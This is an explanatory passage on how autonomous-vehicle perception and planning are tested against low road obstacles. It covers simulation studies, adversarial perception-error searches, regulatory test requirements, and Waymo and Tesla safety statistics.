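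Simulation makes it practical to test hundreds of combinations of conditions. Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran 972 simulated scenarios and then 1,056 harsher ones, varying cloud, rain, fog, the sun's position and objects that partly hid or altered a stop sign. They tested whether five camera models could detect the sign as a car approached at 30 mph (48 km/h). To pass, the models' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and not fall below 0.75 after that.

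Fog and low light reduced performance the most. The system passed many scenarios comfortably, but it failed in clear weather when a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. Its average confidence exceeded 0.75 only within 13.55 metres of the sign. By the team's formula, a car with a one-second reaction time would travel nearly all of that distance before it began to brake. On a simulated rainy night with the same ambulance, confidence rose to about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres closer. A planner with a threshold between those two values would have started braking and then stopped braking.

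A stop sign is tall, red and on the models' list of classes, so the study doesn't measure how the models would handle a timber. The pass criterion would still work well for a timber, because it depends on whether the evidence arrives in time, which an average over all distances can hide.

Vassilev and colleagues also checked their results by driving a real car, and perception got worse in the ways they expected from the simulation. They describe these road tests as limited and warn against relying on simulation alone. The warning matters more for low objects, because the hard cases depend on details that simulators often simplify, such as how much laser light black rubber returns or how a sagging chain breaks up into stray points. If a simulator gives every object a clean outline, the detector will seem more reliable than it is.

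### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

Detection scores generally penalise an error by its size in the image or its distance from the truth. For safety, what matters is whether the error changes what the car does. One way to measure that is

cost of an error = expected penalty of the action chosen − expected penalty of the best action

On the penalty scale used earlier, suppose the true probability that an object is dangerous is 0.10. Slowing is then best, with an expected penalty of 5. If the perception system estimates 0.15, the car still slows, so the error adds no penalty. If it estimates 0.02, the car drives on, which raises the expected penalty to 10. If it estimates 0.25, the car brakes hard, which raises the expected penalty to 8. The first two errors are similar in size (0.05 and 0.08), but only the second changes what the car does.

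Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, went looking for errors that seem small and cause a crash. They worked at the British company Five AI with two planners in the CARLA driving simulator, and their search has two stages:

1. The software hides one vehicle from the planner for the whole run. If that causes a collision, it shortens the gap again and again to find roughly the shortest one that still does.
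2. It then restores some of the missing detections, adds small errors in position and angle, and keeps each change that improves the detection score while the car still crashes.

| Scenario | Missed detections after stage 1 | Missed detections after stage 2 | Average position error after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 | 63 | 55 cm |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 5 cm |
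| Overtaking a parked car | 63 | 2 | 21 cm |
| Turning right | 70 | 6 | 14 cm |
| Turning left across traffic | 48 | 1 | 12 cm |

In the left turn, one missed detection and 383 slightly inaccurate ones were enough to cause a collision. The search used a score that penalises long gaps in detection more than brief ones, which a tracker can usually bridge. Most of the crash-causing errors it found scored higher than a leading real detector did on any of its validation recordings, so a developer who chose between detectors by that score could pick the one that causes a crash.

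The group had already tested the planners with random sampling, adjusting the system until 100 samples of typical detector errors produced no collision in any scenario. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 runs without a collision, and even that figure is optimistic because the group tuned the system until it passed. The targeted search found failures that the random sampling had missed.

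The study by Sadeghi and colleagues doesn't show how often such collisions would happen on the road. When they altered the errors slightly at random, most of the collisions soon disappeared, which suggests that each failure needs a fairly exact combination of errors. The combinations were plausible under their error model, but nobody can add up the probability of all of them. The study also covered only cars. Such a search should find failures more easily with low objects, because real detectors already miss them for long stretches.

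Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, turn the question round. They ask where an unseen object would change the planner's action, and have the car look harder there. The method is meant for use while driving, to save computing:

1. A detector processes a small version of the camera image, 320 pixels along its longer side, and the planner chooses an action.
2. The software inserts a hypothetical object at one point after another on the road ahead and records where it would change that action.
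3. It also lists the real detections on which the action depends, such as a lorry that is making the car slow down.
4. It examines only those parts of the image at higher resolution, updates the action, and repeats the process for up to three rounds.

In the main tests, the planner calculates how hard the car must brake to stop short of anything within 1.2 metres of its centre line and up to 80 metres ahead. The car slows if the required deceleration is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². For a stationary object, the required deceleration is v²/(2 × distance), where v is the car's speed. A timber 50 metres away requires 2.8 m/s² at 60 km/h, so missing it changes what the car does. At 30 km/h it requires only 0.7 m/s², so missing it makes no difference yet.

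On three sets of driving recordings, the method chose the same action in 97.5 to 98.7% of frames as a detector that processed the whole image at 960 pixels, while using about a quarter of the pixels. Most frames need no braking, so agreement is easy in many of them. In the harder frames, where the small image had missed the most important object, the method agreed with the full detector in 88 to 94% of cases, compared with 75 to 81% for processing the whole image at 512 pixels.

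In a simulation of 155 routes, each driven three times, it caused 3.07 unnecessary hard stops per run, compared with 3.97 for the full detector. On the recordings, however, it found slightly fewer of the occasions when braking was necessary. Pham Cong and colleagues report that it found only 24 to 45% of the relevant pedestrians and cyclists missed in the small image, although the 512-pixel version found at most 21%.

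The hypothetical object in these tests was the size of a vehicle, and the detector had no class for timber, so the software might zoom in on the right patch of road and still report nothing. The resolution may also be too low. If the example camera's image is 2,048 pixels wide, shrinking it to 960 pixels makes the 15 cm timber about 1.5 pixels high at 93 metres. But a tester could use the idea without the detector, by inserting hypothetical timbers into recorded drives and counting only the misses that would have changed the car's action.

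### What rules and test programmes require

Regulations give little guidance on testing for low obstacles. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Its first version, from 2020, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. In its track tests, the car must avoid a stationary car, a stationary motorcycle, a pedestrian who stands in the lane or crosses it at 5 km/h, and a target that blocks the lane wholly or partly. The regulation sets no height for the blocking target, and none of the listed pedestrians is lying down. At 60 km/h, the system must detect at least 46 metres ahead. Testers verify that distance with a road user as the target, so a car could pass and still detect a 15 cm timber much too late.

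The UN's broader method for assessing automated driving combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring in service. It lets an assessor ask about debris, but doesn't set a debris size or speed at which a car fails.

China's GB/T 41798, a 2022 standard for track tests of automated driving functions, includes traffic cones and similar roadworks equipment in the lane. Cones are fairly low, but they are brightly coloured to stand out, so a car that avoids them may still miss a strip of black tyre.

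Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, tests emergency braking with dummies of an upright adult and a child about 1.15 metres tall. In the protocols used from 2023 to 2025, the crossing tests ran at up to 60 km/h, and a car earned points for avoiding the dummy or hitting it more slowly. These tests didn't include a person lying in the road, who is perhaps a quarter of the child dummy's height and has a quite different outline.

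The most exact test with a low object checks for the opposite error, phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something harmless. Under the US emergency-braking standard issued in 2024, a car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks trenches. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 2.5 cm thick. The car fails if the system adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more. This is a sensible check, but the standard has no matching test with a low object that the car must not hit. A manufacturer could pass this test with a system that ignores all flat metal, including a loading ramp.

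ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but classifies a chain as road. Developers following the standard identify conditions that could trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and look for conditions they don't yet know about. The standard specifies a process but doesn't set a pass mark, so two developers can both follow it and choose very different minimum object sizes.

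More specific US tests may follow. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking in which NHTSA would ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving, and eventually identify skills that it can check with objective, repeatable tests. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million project with an industry group to gather data for the first US performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Neither description mentions low objects, but repeatable tests for them would be easy enough to specify, using a standard timber, a standard chain and a dummy lying down.

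### Company safety figures

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety data. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, its researchers found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. The insurance-claim figures in the previous section are consistent with this result. Waymo chose the human benchmark, which is a reason for caution, but small changes to the benchmark couldn't explain a difference that large.

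Critics have a stronger point about deaths. US drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company needs about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Another objection is that crash rates leave out disruptive behaviour that damages nothing, such as driving past a flare into a fire scene without hitting anything. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA told driverless-car developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with emergency crews. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the examples included cars that failed to respond to flares and traffic cones, both of which can be low objects.

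Tesla's main figures are for driver assistance. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot. Critics object that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and that Tesla counts mainly crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint. Also, when the software misses a low obstacle such as a ladder and the driver steers around it, those miles still count as crash-free.

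Neither Waymo's nor Tesla's figures isolate low obstacles. Waymo's comparison sorts crashes into 11 types, and hitting a timber counts as a single-vehicle crash, as does hitting a pole. Tesla's headline figure is not broken down by the object hit.

Each company's mileage suggests how well it could estimate its failure rate. If cars meet one low obstacle per 100,000 miles, Waymo's 220 million driverless miles would include about 2,200 encounters. If there were no failures, Waymo could put an upper bound of about 0.14% on its failure rate. If there were some, it could estimate the rate fairly well. Tesla's 380,000 driverless miles would include about four encounters. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few encounters, but the exact formula shows that even four successes out of four can't rule out a failure rate of 50%.
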